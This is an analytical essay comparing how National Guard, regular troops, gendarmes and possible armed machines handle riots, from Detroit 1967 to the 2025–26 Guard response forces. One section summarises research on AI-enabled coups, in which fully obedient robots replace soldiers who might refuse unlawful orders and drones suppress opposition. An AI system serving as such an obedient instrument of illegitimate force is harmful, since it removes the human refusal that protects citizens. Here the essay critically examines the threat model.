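By the afternoon of 30 July 1967, a week after rioting broke out in Detroit, the part-time soldiers of the Michigan National Guard's 46th Infantry Division had fired 156,391 rounds. The regular paratroopers in the other half of the city had fired 206. The Army's official history gives both counts and reports that between 35 and 40 percent of the paratroopers, including most of their sergeants, had fought in Vietnam. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training for war is what makes soldiers dangerous to civilians.

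The paratroopers had more combat training than the other force but did less of the shooting, which suggests that combat training was not the main problem. The general who commanded both forces attributed the difference to discipline. On this view, the outcome depends on whether soldiers obey orders about firing, whether their officers can stop them, and whether anyone has prepared them for the job. Kent State and Compton fit this view fairly well. Bloody Sunday fits less well because the soldiers who fired there were also professional paratroopers, although their commander had disobeyed his orders.

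### Detroit, July 1967

The riot began on Sunday 23 July, and the Guard went in first. Guardsmen entered the city with rounds in the chamber, safety catches on, and only broad guidance from the state about when to shoot. Late on Monday President Lyndon Johnson sent in the regulars and took the Guard into federal service. Lieutenant General John Throckmorton took command of both. He gave the eastern half of the city to the paratroopers and left the western half to the Guard.

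The guardsmen thought they were fighting snipers, but the Kerner Commission, which Johnson appointed to study that summer's riots, found that most of the hundreds of sniper reports received by police headquarters were false. The Army logged ten such reports. Throckmorton noticed that when a guardsman fired one shot to put out a street light, headquarters could receive three to five reports of snipers. One young guardsman said that about 75 of his comrades had fired at residential buildings after somebody's rifle went off by accident. In a survey of 295 men from a Guard artillery battalion, 46 percent said they had fired a weapon during the riot.

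On the Tuesday evening a machine-gunner on a Guard tank heard shots and asked where they had come from. His assistant pointed to a flash in an apartment window, and the gunner opened fire, killing a four-year-old girl and nearly severing her aunt's arm. The paratroopers in Detroit had also learned to return fire, and many had done it in Vietnam, but they mostly held their fire. Their restraint weakens the case for blaming the girl's death on combat training, even though firing back at a flash is what a machine-gunner does in battle.

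Throckmorton had toured the city before he took command and had seen nothing that justified loaded weapons. His first order to Major General Simmons, commander of the 46th Division, was to have the men unload their weapons and put the ammunition in their pockets. They were to load and fire only when an officer told them to, and to stop shooting looters. Under the order, a nervous soldier had to find an officer and persuade him that there was a target before he could shoot.

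Congressman Porter Hardy later called the policy "preposterous" because he thought it exposed soldiers to snipers and forbade them to defend themselves. Throckmorton replied that the way to deal with a sniper was to locate him and then root him out methodically, under an officer's supervision. He said he had faced "trigger-happy, nervous soldiers" and had no intention of letting them shoot innocent people. Years later, he wished he had simply said that they lacked discipline with their weapons.

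The order took days to reach the men. Throckmorton gave it by word of mouth on Monday evening, and Simmons, who had to pass it on, favoured shooting looters. Michigan's senior Guard officer said later that "we disagreed with the policy entirely". The troops were also hard to reach, because the division had 961 men spread over 90 posts on Thursday, 27 July. That day the Army sent Major General Charles Stone to Detroit as Throckmorton's deputy. Stone talked to about 500 guardsmen at their posts on Thursday and Friday and found that 90 percent still had loaded weapons. Simmons put the order in writing at about one o'clock on Friday morning, more than three days after receiving it. It required soldiers who came under fire to take cover and wait for an officer.

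After the written order went out, Throckmorton said, the guardsmen showed "practically perfect fire discipline" for the last three days of July. This is the best evidence from Detroit that discipline matters, because the men, their training and the city had not changed. The ammunition counts weaken this evidence. Between Friday evening and Sunday afternoon, the Guard's total rose by 815 rounds and the regulars' by four. That was a huge drop from the roughly 30,000 rounds a day of the first five days, but it was still short of perfect, unless some units were late in reporting earlier fire. The riot was also ending, so the order cannot explain the whole drop. By Friday morning the city was calm enough for guardsmen to begin relieving federal troops in some precincts.

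### How much the comparison proves

The regulars faced easier conditions. When they went onto the streets on Tuesday, incidents had fallen by about half from Monday. Cyrus Vance, the president's representative, had put them on the east side partly because incidents were rising there, but from Tuesday night most of the shooting was on the west side. Throckmorton conceded that regulars there would probably have had similar difficulties.

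He also came to doubt the count of the Guard's rounds, since men may have lost ammunition or failed to hand it in. But if only one in ten of those rounds had been fired, the Guard would still have fired about 75 times as many as the regulars. Troop numbers do not explain the gap either, because on 27 July the Guard had only two and a half times as many men at its posts as the regulars did. One regular battalion in the busiest part of the eastern sector finished its mission without firing a shot. Luck and location must explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

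Some of the difference between the airborne units and the Guard may have nothing to do with discipline. The airborne units were racially mixed, while the Guard was largely white, and black residents of Detroit complained of racial bias among both guardsmen and police. People greeted the paratroopers warmly and were sorry to see them go. If Reicher and Stott are right about crowds, soldiers whom residents regard as fair will meet less hostility and have fewer reasons to shoot.

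Combat experience may have helped as well. Throckmorton thought that all untested troops tended to be trigger-happy. A sergeant who has been under fire in Vietnam may be quicker to recognise that a distant bang is no threat, and the men around him will follow his example. If so, combat experience can correct some of the habits that combat training produces. The evidence for this is mostly one general's opinion of his own regulars, so it deserves some caution.

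The Detroit deployment also tested only part of crowd control. The soldiers faced looting, arson and scattered gunfire, and they spent much of their time at fixed posts. The paratroopers fired only 206 rounds, which shows that combat troops can hold their fire, but holding fire at a roadblock is easier than moving an angry march down a street or picking one bottle-thrower out of it. Stone recommended that every patrol include police and that the police make the arrests.

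The deaths in Detroit make it hard to argue that civilian training kept people alive there. Of the 43 people who died, police officers killed 20 and very likely 21. The Guard killed seven and very likely nine, and the regulars killed one, a 19-year-old who ran into a paratrooper's line of fire. The police were there throughout and did much of the chasing, so these totals don't show which force was most careful.

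Discipline makes a force better at following rules about crowds, so its conduct also depends heavily on whether its commander chooses humane ones. Throckmorton told the Guard it was better to let a man get away with a few dollars' worth of goods than to shoot him. If he had agreed with the Guard's leaders about looters, his paratroopers might have carried out that policy as faithfully as they carried out his, and shot more accurately than the Guard did.

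### What the Army changed after Detroit

On this view, the remedy is preparation. The Army's leaders were largely satisfied with their regulars but worried about the Guard, whose civil disturbance training had been minimal. They had a selfish reason to care, since politicians might start sending for regulars first if the Guard kept failing, and the Army wanted to be the last resort.

Vance thought much of the trouble came from unclear orders. Throckmorton's instructions set out four steps in the use of force: unloaded rifles with sheathed bayonets, unloaded rifles with bare bayonets, tear gas, and loaded rifles with bare bayonets. Vance wanted to add a step in which soldiers carried ammunition but loaded and fired only on an officer's authority. He also wanted the rules printed on a pocket card for soldiers. Such a card can remove some excuses, but it does not guarantee restraint, since the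 paratroopers in Derry also carried one.

None of the steps involved a shield or baton. Tear gas was the only less-lethal weapon among them, and the troops never used it in Detroit. At first only Throckmorton could approve it, and one request to use gas grenades against a sniper took so long to go up and down the chain of command that the gas was no longer needed. The Army's chief of staff then let company commanders decide, but they never used that authority. The Guard's gas dispensers suited large crowds, but the looters moved in small groups, and few rifles had the launchers needed to reach them. Vance suspected that using gas on the first or second day might have dispersed the looters before the sniping began, though he admitted this was speculation.

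The Kerner Commission thought the Guard had the wrong equipment because Washington had outfitted it for war. The Commission opposed tanks and machine guns in cities, suggested soft hats in place of helmet liners, and wanted a short-range carbine to replace the M1 rifle, which could kill people several blocks away. Throckmorton's report, by contrast, asked for a platoon of tanks in any large task force, because armour had impressed people in Detroit. The Army kept the rifle, the bayonet and the helmet liner, and the guardsmen at Kent State still carried M1s in 1970.

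The Army gave the Guard more riot training from August 1967, but Guardsmen had to fit it around civilian jobs, and each man received a few days of it. In the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, soldiers in several cities fired far less than the Guard had in Detroit. This suggests that preparation may have helped, but commanders had also learned from Detroit, and tighter orders may have done as much as the training to reduce the shooting.

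More drill could not settle a disagreement about the troops' purpose. After Detroit, the Guard itself recommended that police and guardsmen be authorized to shoot looters and arsonists as soon as disorder broke out, and that radio and television announce this. A guardsman who agreed could learn every formation in the manual and still have the wrong idea of minimum force when deployed.

### Northern Ireland and the gendarmeries

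The British Army went much further in Northern Ireland. In the early 1970s it set up teams to train battalions before their tours. Soldiers patrolled mock streets in Kent and West Germany while other soldiers played rioters, gunmen and hostile residents, and instructors tested them on when the Yellow Card allowed them to shoot. Preparation took weeks, and often longer when a battalion added its own exercises, for a tour that commonly lasted four months. Many units then went back to training for a war against the Soviet army and had to prepare again before their next tour.

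Nobody can say with much confidence how many lives this saved. British soldiers never again killed so many people at a march in Northern Ireland, but from the mid-1970s the government also handed the lead in security back to the police, so soldiers faced fewer marches. Units can learn bad habits on the streets as easily as good ones, as the paratroopers who went to Derry had done in Belfast. A battalion that is proud of those habits probably needs outsiders to correct them.

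A constabulary force avoids the problem of turning fighters into police, because its members join to do police work. Several European countries have one, and China uses its People's Armed Police for internal security. Recruits to the French gendarmerie must pass a competition to enter, then spend most of a year learning law, investigation and arrest as well as weapons. France's mobile gendarmes specialise in public order. They serve in permanent squadrons, which return together to Saint-Astier for refresher training against mock rioters. They also police real demonstrations regularly, so their sergeants have handled more crowds than an infantry sergeant is likely to see in a career.

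Using gendarmes is the most convincing form of the remedy, but it does not always work. Portugal's gendarmerie, the GNR, had police training and still treated England fans as one group in 2004. Gendarmes have the skills to deal with troublemakers individually, but their commanders must still order them to do so.

Building a gendarmerie is also slow. A government could train its first class of recruits in about a year, but experienced sergeants and commanders take much longer to develop. Until then, the state has to respond to riots with police, soldiers, or soldiers who have had some extra training.

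### The Guard reaction forces of 2025 and 2026

The United States has chosen to give National Guard troops extra training. In August 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that required Guard troops in every state to be ready to help police with "quelling civil disturbances", according to Defense One's *Trump orders up 'quick reaction force' of Guard troops for law enforcement* (2025). The order also called for a standing quick reaction force that could deploy anywhere in the country.

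Press reports often treated this national force and the forces that each state had to prepare as the same thing. Star Tribune's *Pentagon readying thousands of Guard ‘reaction forces’ as U.S. mission widens* describes Pentagon plans for the national force. Its members had to be ready by 1 January 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon developing National Guard quick reaction force for civil unrest* (2025). The state forces, which the Guard calls response forces, had until 1 April.

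The National Guard Bureau's *National Guard Response Force Implementation* (2025) set the terms for the state forces. Major General Ronald Burkett, the Guard's director of operations, signed the memo on 31 October. Each of 53 states and territories had to supply up to 500 people, but no more than a tenth of its authorised strength. The national ceiling is 26,500. Washington, D.C., had separate arrangements. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that most states received a target of 500, while small ones such as Delaware received 250. A quarter of each force must be ready to deploy within eight hours, half within twelve and all of it within a day.

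The basic course teaches soldiers to manage crowds, calm people down, use a handheld radio, move in formation, handle batons and shields, and increase force in stages. It also includes a general class on civil disturbances. A second level adds Tasers and pepper spray, and only instructors who have passed a specialist course in non-lethal weapons may teach it. This training is much closer to police work than the bayonet drills of 1967 were. *Statement by Mark R. Ditlevson*, written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, says that Guard training emphasises de-escalation, respect for civil liberties and strict adherence to the rules for the use of force.

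Training time and equipment are more limited. The National Guard Bureau authorised five extra training days for each state and promised crowd control equipment for only half of each force, up to 250 sets. States can also use their ordinary training days and may already own some shields. But if a state relied on the federal allotment and sent all 500 people to a riot, 250 of them would lack the equipment their training depends on and would have fewer ways to respond to thrown bottles than those who had it.

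State Guards already had quick-reaction forces for natural disasters and civil disturbances, and the plan gave these more people and riot training, a US official told ABC News (2025). Major William Keahi, who trains Hawaii's force, said the concept was not new, but the level of funding was, according to *Hawaiʻi National Guard Modernizes its National Guard Response Force* (2026), an article from DVIDS, the US military's own media service. The article also acknowledges that the older forces varied in composition, training and equipment.

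Each state's senior Guard officer decides which units take part, and some choose units that have little to do with combat. Michigan's force includes a transport battalion, which passed a multi-day test on 13 March 2026, according to DVIDS's *246th Transportation Battalion validated for National Guard Response Force mission* (2026). Hawaii assembled more than 500 people, mostly soldiers from several Army Guard units, along with Air Guard security airmen who also helped train the rest. One of the soldiers, Lieutenant Jerod Zheng, works in law enforcement as a civilian and said the crowd training resembled his police training, with some differences. Truck drivers and police officers may have fewer combat reflexes to unlearn than riflemen, so even a good record for these forces would not prove that preparation can make infantry safe for crowd control.

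A certificate shows that troops performed well in an exercise. In Hawaii, the soldiers took turns playing protesters and responders. This is useful practice, but a soldier playing a protester knows when to stop, and nobody in the line seriously fears that he has a gun. Fear was a large part of the problem at Kent State and in Derry, and a five-day course can reproduce only a little of it.

By late 2026 the deadline for the state forces had passed, but the national force was still disputed. The Distraction Index, a news-rating website, reports in *Trump Executive Order on National Guard 'Quick Reaction Force' for Civil Disturbances* that Democratic senators were pressing the Pentagon in late October to be more open about the force, citing one local newspaper headline. On 29 October Hegseth signed new guidance for the Guard troops already on the streets of Washington. Nieberg (2026) reports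 in *Guardsmen on DC mission to get more patrol cars, boats and Humvees* that the guidance forbids issuing bayonets to the troops and lets them detain people briefly but not arrest them.

Critics object to having troops ready for civil disturbances in the first place. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that standard timelines, courses and equipment for this work can quietly become permanent. In the Star Tribune report, Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the administration was increasing its ability to use the Guard over governors' objections. If fear of bad results has made governments hesitate, a successful training programme would remove some of that hesitation for any president who inherited the force.

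### How long it takes to prepare people

The time needed to prepare soldiers depends on what they have to learn. In Detroit, Throckmorton wanted guardsmen to keep their rifles unloaded, which required no new skill. A willing chain of command could have done this in an evening, but it took more than three days to put the order in writing, mostly because the guardsmen's own commanders disagreed with him and the men were scattered.

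Teaching new skills takes longer, though class time is often the smallest part. The response forces had 152 days between Burkett's memo and the April deadline, and just over seven months from the executive order, for a programme that added only five training days. The rest went on choosing people, finding instructors, delivering equipment and fitting the training around civilian jobs. A full-time battalion that already had shields could do the same course in a week. British battalions bound for Northern Ireland, which were full-time and had dedicated instructors, still needed several weeks. They were preparing for gunmen and bombs as well as crowds, and the Army had seen how serious a unit's mistakes could be.

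None of these courses gave soldiers the experience of a mobile gendarme, who needs most of a year in school and then years of policing demonstrations. Units also lose the skills taught in short courses, because some guardsmen leave and the rest go back to driving trucks or practising for war. Each state therefore has to certify its force again at least once a year.

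## The arguments on whether reconfigurable machines remove the barrier

Soldiers take months to prepare for riots, and their skills fade within a year or so. The owner of an armed machine might be able to reconfigure it much faster, by changing its instructions, settings, model weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training) or equipment. Some writers' arguments imply that this would remove the informal barrier. Others think machines would be unfit to police anyone, and still others think they could do it better than people. Most of these writers were thinking of coups or battlefields, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to marches.

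### Why the barrier might disappear

The fullest argument about obedient machines concerns coups. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assume systems far beyond those of 2025, which surpass top human experts at work such as weapons design and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. Their argument about armies runs roughly like this:

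1. Even a dictator needs other people to use force for him, and people sometimes refuse orders they think illegal or wrong.
2. Advanced AI could replace those people with machines that obey one person or a small group.
3. Leaders would have reasons to want such machines, and a crisis or a rivalry between states could push armies to deploy them without proper safeguards.
4. A leader who had them could therefore use force at home without winning anyone over.

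A leader attempting a coup would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not make clear which takes priority.

In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that American soldiers were very much opposed to breaking the law, and that President Trump had met friction from the military when he wanted help deterring certain protests. He thought it might be completely legal under current law to program robots simply to follow the president's instructions. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that as machines replace officials and soldiers,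 nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or stall in carrying it out. It cites South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

This is an argument about loyalty and refusal, so it concerns a force's willingness and not its skill. If American infantry were the best riot police in the world, Forethought's argument would work just as well, because they could still say no. To reach the claim that machines would remove the barrier of unfitness, someone has to make a different argument, which Forethought does not defend:

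1. Governments sometimes keep combat troops off the streets because they expect them to police badly.
2. The troops stay unfit because people retrain slowly and unevenly.
3. A machine force could take a new configuration at once, and every copy would take the same one.
4. Somebody has already developed a configuration that polices crowds well, and the machines can carry the equipment it needs.
5. A government with such a force would therefore lose this reason for holding back.

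The history is good evidence that people retrain slowly and unevenly. Throckmorton's order to unload their weapons took days to reach the guardsmen in Detroit, but he might have reconfigured a whole force of machines on the evening he gave it.

Forethought comes closest to a claim about skill in its description of advanced AI. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, each far more skilled and knowledgeable than a person, and it expects similar arguments to hold for physical work. In an appendix, it also warns that someone could quickly repurpose general-purpose robots as a military force. But the barrier concerns turning soldiers into police, which may well be harder than turning civilian machines into soldiers, because a machine policing a march has to leave almost everybody unhurt, and one seizing a ministry does not.

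Forethought's later work also mentions that AI could remove the friction that slows leaders down in any large bureaucracy. This is closer to a question of ability, since an organisation that intends to obey may still take months to find instructors and buy shields.

The weakest part of the argument about skill is the assumption that a good configuration already exists, since a bad one can be copied just as quickly. In Derry, one company of paratroopers held its fire while another killed people. If every soldier had been a copy of the others, either both companies would have fired or neither would have. Forethought sees a similar danger in hacking, because machines that share software may share vulnerabilities.

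The arguments about loyalty and skill also apply to different kinds of ruler. Someone staging a coup may not care about using minimum force. One Forethought scenario ends with thousands of small drones patrolling a capital, "quashing any opposition", and their lack of policing skill would do little to deter whoever sent them. Skill matters more to an elected leader who wants a square cleared without deaths. Machines that are good at crowd control could make such a leader quicker to send in force, even one with no thought of a coup.

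### Why machines might stay unfit

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic think machines would police badly. They made the argument in a joint report, *Shaking the Foundations* (May 2014). The accompanying release, Human Rights Watch's *Keep 'Killer Robots' Out of Policing* (2014), called the report the first to assess in detail the risks of killer robots in law enforcement. They expanded the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

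They agree that governments will try to switch the machines. The 2014 report said that weapons built for war "could easily be adapted" for police work, including riot control. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author in 2025, still expected their use to spread to law enforcement and border control, according to the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Her objection is to what would happen next. It concerns autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets on the basis of sensor data without a person approving each attack:

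1. In police work, force must be necessary and in proportion to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life.
2. Applying these tests takes judgement about people, such as reading a face or a tone of voice, guessing what someone means to do, and talking him out of it.
3. Machines lack this judgement, and nobody can program or train them for every situation.
4. Autonomous weapons would therefore use force arbitrarily, even when their owners had set them up for police work.

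Crowds make the judgement harder. As the 2025 report points out, peaceful marchers may shove, cover their faces or carry mock weapons to make a point. A man throwing a punch may have started the fight or may be defending himself against a counter-demonstrator. An officer may need to know a march's political history and the reputation of the people in it to tell whether it is about to turn violent.

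The machine may also change the behaviour it is meant to interpret. Someone facing an armed robot might not know how to act, and his fear might look like a threat. Police at the poll tax march made a similar mistake about hostility they had helped to create.

Human Rights Watch has adjusted its claims about technology over the years. In 2014 it stressed that nobody could program a robot in advance for every case, and it thought robots that could restrain people or take prisoners were a remote prospect. By 2025 it was also discussing systems that learn from data, and it noted that companies were selling software they said could spot weapons on video. It now qualified one of its doubts with "at least at this point", though it still thought a machine would probably never read people as well as a person does. It also saw little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff. That claim is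 probably the weakest now, because AI systems talk fluently and often persuasively, though it is much less certain that an angry man would listen to one that was pointing a weapon at him.

Human Rights Watch also makes the wrong comparison for assessing the barrier. It mostly compares machines with a capable, humane police officer, but a government considering sending in the army would be choosing between machines and soldiers. A robot that often misread faces might still have hurt fewer people in the Bogside than Support Company did. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but answers that people can also respect rights and face the consequences when they don't. That is a serious point about accountability, but it doesn't show whether machines or soldiers would injure fewer people.

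Even if machines are as unfit for crowd control as Human Rights Watch believes, the barrier could still disappear, because a government that wrongly trusted its machines would stop hesitating to use them against marchers, who would be the first people harmed by the mistake.

Human Rights Watch also objects that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting one decide to kill violates human dignity. Better technology would not answer this objection. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that the theoretical case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a ban. This is a reason to create a legal limit, but it does not show that the machines would handle crowds badly.

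The argument about judgement is also weak when applied to machines that people steer. An officer who watches through a camera from a control room and decides when to fire uses his own judgement, although he may see less than he would in the street. Human Rights Watch has mainly demanded meaningful human control over force, and it was still warning about the loss of that control in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

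Human Rights Watch and Forethought largely agree on willingness. The 2014 report warned that an autocrat could use autonomous weapons against protesters with a level of violence that might make human troops rebel. The 2025 report quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, who thinks the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they rarely used it. The machines' ability to police a crowd matters little if people are too frightened to march.

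### Why machines might police better

The opposite view began as an argument about war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology developed it in the 2000s, with some of the money coming from the US Army Research Office. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, predicted that robots could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

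1. Soldiers harm civilians partly because they are afraid, angry or frustrated, and because they want to survive.
2. Designers can leave these emotions out of a robot, and a commander can sacrifice it, so it has no need to shoot first and ask questions later.
3. Robots will have sensors that observe a battlefield better than people can.
4. Robots could therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, even if they still made mistakes.

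A later defence of such weapons, *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, calls this by far the most compelling case that autonomy could bring moral gains. But Arkin's argument was a forecast about combat, based partly on technology he expected to arrive.

A robot is appealing for policing because it doesn't need to shoot to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may have to decide whether to fire before he knows what the man is reaching for, because waiting could get the soldier killed. If only a robot is at risk, it can wait to see whether the man pulls out a phone. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Asaro observes that officers who use lethal force almost always say they were defending themselves, but a robot has no right of self-defence. He meant this as an objection to arming robots, but a robot that followed his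 principle and fired only to save someone else might shoot far less often than an officer.

Some writers on policing expect similar benefits. The law professor Elizabeth Joh suggests in *Policing Police Robots* that robots could keep officers out of volatile situations and might also reduce injuries to suspects by helping police make safer arrests and searches. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, notes that officers who believe they are in danger can panic or overreact. It thinks this may have happened when police killed the motorist Philando Castile in 2016.

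Fear probably explains much of the shooting at Kent State, in Detroit and in Derry, so removing it would help. But removing fear would not have helped in Compton, where the Marines stayed calm and misunderstood two words, or stopped the soldiers in Glenfada Park who apparently shot people they knew were harmless. A machine might act without the contempt those soldiers had for the people in front of them, but it would still carry out an order given out of contempt. Michigan's Guard leaders wanted looters shot, and machines could have followed that policy without anger.

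Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also hold people back. A robot would feel no fear or anger, but it would also lack the natural reluctance to kill another person. Even without emotions, it may have learned to treat some people as more threatening than others. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro asks how automation would affect racial discrimination in police violence, and whether robots could meet the legal and moral requirements for police use of force at all.

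A more recent proposal would keep the soldiers and add a machine to restrain them. In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) start from the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed and confronted the American troops who were killing villagers. They imagine a drone in his role that might advise the soldiers below, report them to headquarters or even threaten to shoot them. They say that such a drone is not yet possible and that nobody knows whether it would reduce harm to civilians. In Derry, even a drone that could only give advice might have told Major Loden that his men were firing at people who were running away. If it worked, soldiers would become somewhat fitter for crowd control without much retraining.

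### Why a safer force may see more use

If fear of killing people makes leaders hesitate, then a force that kills fewer people is easier to send. Machines that police better than soldiers could therefore lead to more domestic use of force. Suppose machines injured a tenth as many people per deployment as soldiers, but governments sent them out twenty times as often. The total number of injuries would double, and that total would not include people who stayed home from a march because they expected armed machines there.

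In the best-known police case, Dallas officers in 2016 used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman who had shot at police. The law professor Ryan Calo said that people should worry less about extreme cases like this one than about robots becoming routine, and the Future of Life Institute thinks their low risk makes routine use more likely. Hot Air's *The advent of police killer robots* (2016) quotes Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, on the concerns lethal robots will raise, and gives its own example of a suspect who has stopped firing while every officer is safely behind cover. Police would probably not start a gun battle then, but commanders might be quicker to send a robot.

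Asaro compares robots with SWAT teams, the heavily armed police squads in the United States. Departments created them for bank robberies and armed riots, but by his account they now overwhelmingly serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. The comparison shows that police can turn an emergency tool into a routine one. But SWAT officers still face danger when they serve a warrant, so the teams' spread isn't evidence that lower risk leads to wider use.

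These examples mostly concern danger to officers, whereas the informal barrier depends on danger to the public. Robots could reduce either danger without reducing the other. A remotely controlled machine with a rifle protects its operator but may be no safer for the crowd. A leader who feared a massacre would still have reason to keep it away unless he believed it would also spare bystanders.

Some of the extra deployments would save lives if competent machines replaced frightened guardsmen carrying battle rifles, or protected people whom a riot had left without police. Good training also makes a human force, such as a Guard reaction force, easier for a president to send, but its members can still refuse to clear a peaceful square. If machines were both skilled and fully obedient, neither a lack of skill nor the risk of refusal would hinder a leader who wanted to break up a lawful protest.

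The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, has proposed rules that would stop police from using robots to hurt or physically threaten people. Such a ban would give up any safety benefits robots might offer in order to keep force difficult to use.

### The facts in dispute

Moral argument alone cannot settle the disagreement, because much of it turns on facts:

- **Does fear of bad policing keep governments from sending troops?** If it doesn't, machines have no barrier of this kind to remove, and safer machines would not lead to more deployments by removing it. Human Rights Watch's case against the weapons would be unaffected.
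- **Can anyone build a configuration that polices a mixed crowd with minimum force?** Human Rights Watch doubts it for any weapon that chooses its own targets. People who expect the barrier to disappear, or machines to police better than soldiers, have to assume that someone eventually will.
- **Would a change of software be enough?** The switch may also need new equipment and testing, and identical copies may behave differently in streets their designers never saw.
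- **How much of the harm that soldiers do comes from fear and anger?** Arkin's case is strong if the answer is most of it. It is weaker if misunderstandings and cruel orders do much of the damage, or if compassion prevents more killing than fear causes.
- **How do crowds react to armed machines?** Human Rights Watch expects people to behave in ways that a machine could misread. Arkin's argument carries over to policing only if they don't, or if the machine can cope when they do.
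- **Would leaders find out that their machines were unfit before using them on a crowd?** If they learned only afterwards, unfitness would not have held them back the first time.
- **How much more often do governments use force when it becomes safer?** A small increase would leave the public better off with careful machines, while a large one could cancel the benefit.

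## Whether military experience makes policing more violent: the measurements

If training for war makes people worse at police work, the effect should show in ordinary records as well as in famous shootings. Researchers have looked for it among police officers who used to be soldiers, and among soldiers whom governments send out on patrol. Several have found more violence, but that alone says little about training, because at least five things could cause it:

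- Armies may attract or accept people who were already more violent.
- Military training may teach habits that do harm in police work.
- Combat may change the people who go through it.
- Commanders may send soldiers and veterans to more dangerous places.
- Soldiers may expect to escape punishment for abuse.

The remedy depends on the cause. If soldiers hurt people because nobody prosecutes them, better prosecutors would help more than riot training. If soldiers only look violent because they work in violent places, they may be as fit for police work as the police.

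### Veterans in American police departments

In 2009, the US Justice Department and the International Association of Chiefs of Police published a guide to recruiting veterans. The Marshall Project's *When warriors put on the badge* (2017) quotes its warning that long periods in combat might lead returning officers to confuse combat with civilian crime and use force badly.

Reingle Gonzalez, Bishopp and colleagues (2019), in *Does military veteran status and deployment history impact officer involved shootings?*, used ten years of Dallas Police Department records to test whether military experience made officers more likely to be involved in shootings. Their case-control study of 516 officers matched those who had been in a shooting with officers of the same sex who never had, and used military discharge papers to identify who had served and who had deployed. Veterans who had deployed were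 2.9 times as likely as non-veterans to have been in a shooting. Veterans who had never deployed were 1.94 times as likely, according to The Marshall Project's *Police with military experience more likely to shoot* (2018).

These figures compare odds, and a case-control study cannot show how common shootings are. If, for example, 2 in every 100 non-veterans were in a shooting over ten years, odds 2.9 times as high would mean between five and six in every 100 deployed veterans, and the great majority would not have fired at anyone in that time.

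The association also appeared among veterans who stayed at home. If it is real, combat cannot be the whole reason for it, because these veterans had not been to war. The higher figure for deployed veterans may reflect something that happened to them abroad, but many people deploy without seeing any fighting. Reingle Gonzalez and colleagues left the effect of direct combat to future studies.

The study's main weakness is that it could not rule out many other causes. Veterans may volunteer for armed squads or for night shifts in violent districts, where any officer would be more likely to shoot. In *With a broad brush*, a reply in the same journal, Cartwright and Morgan (2021) called the results "not incorrect, per se" but limited because the analysis left out confounding factors, other differences between the groups that could produce the same result. RTI, the research institute where Morgan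 works, objected that the study had considered only officers' job descriptions and military status, and added that officers probably had good grounds to shoot in most of the cases. The study measures who fires, so shooting a gunman to save a hostage counts the same as shooting a man holding a phone.

*An exploration of use of force among law enforcement officers* (2024), a later study of the same department, had more mixed results. It used force reports from 2020 and covered milder actions, from an officer's presence to drawing a weapon or using nonlethal force. Veterans as a whole did not have significantly higher odds of using force, although by another measure their risk was about 35 percent higher. Army veterans did have higher odds, and nearly twice the risk across all categories, but they used significantly less force per incident. Marine veterans displayed their weapons less often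 per incident.

This pattern could arise if Army veterans answered more of the dangerous calls and ended them quickly, or if they started more fights and won them. The data come from one department in an unusual year, with a pandemic and large protests, and splitting veterans by branch makes it more likely that a statistically significant result will appear by chance.

The Marshall Project found more use of force among veterans in Boston and Miami too. But *Military experience among police officers*, a survey in a large urban department, found that veterans saw slightly less danger around them than their colleagues did, which is not what one would expect if the Army had taught them to see enemies everywhere. There is some American evidence that veterans are more likely to shoot, but hardly any that infantry training in particular is to blame.

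### Whether combat itself changes people

Comparing soldiers who went to war with those who did not removes some of the difficulty, because both groups enlisted and had military training. But it introduces a new problem, since a commander may take his best soldiers to war and leave the troublesome ones at home.

Bruhn, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Effects of Combat Deployments on Veterans’ Outcomes*. US Army managers assign new recruits to brigades using a few recorded characteristics, and the recruits have almost no say. The researchers could therefore compare men who had the same military job and arrived at the same base in the same year, but whose brigades went to war at different times. Their sample was 157,415 men who joined combat brigades between 2005 and 2015.

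An average deployment of ten months raised a soldier's chance of a combat wound by 4.4 percentage points. But Bruhn and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that it made him more likely to be dismissed from the Army for misconduct or to go to prison. Soldiers whose brigades suffered heavier casualties did no worse on either measure than soldiers who deployed for the same length of time in brigades with fewer casualties.

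They did find that changes in soldiers' recorded characteristics explained at least a third of the variation in noncombat deaths between yearly intakes. When the Army struggled to fill its ranks in the 2000s, it accepted more people with low test scores and gave more waivers for felony convictions. The finding concerns soldiers' own deaths, not violence against others, but it shows how easily people can blame war for a trend that began with changes in recruitment.

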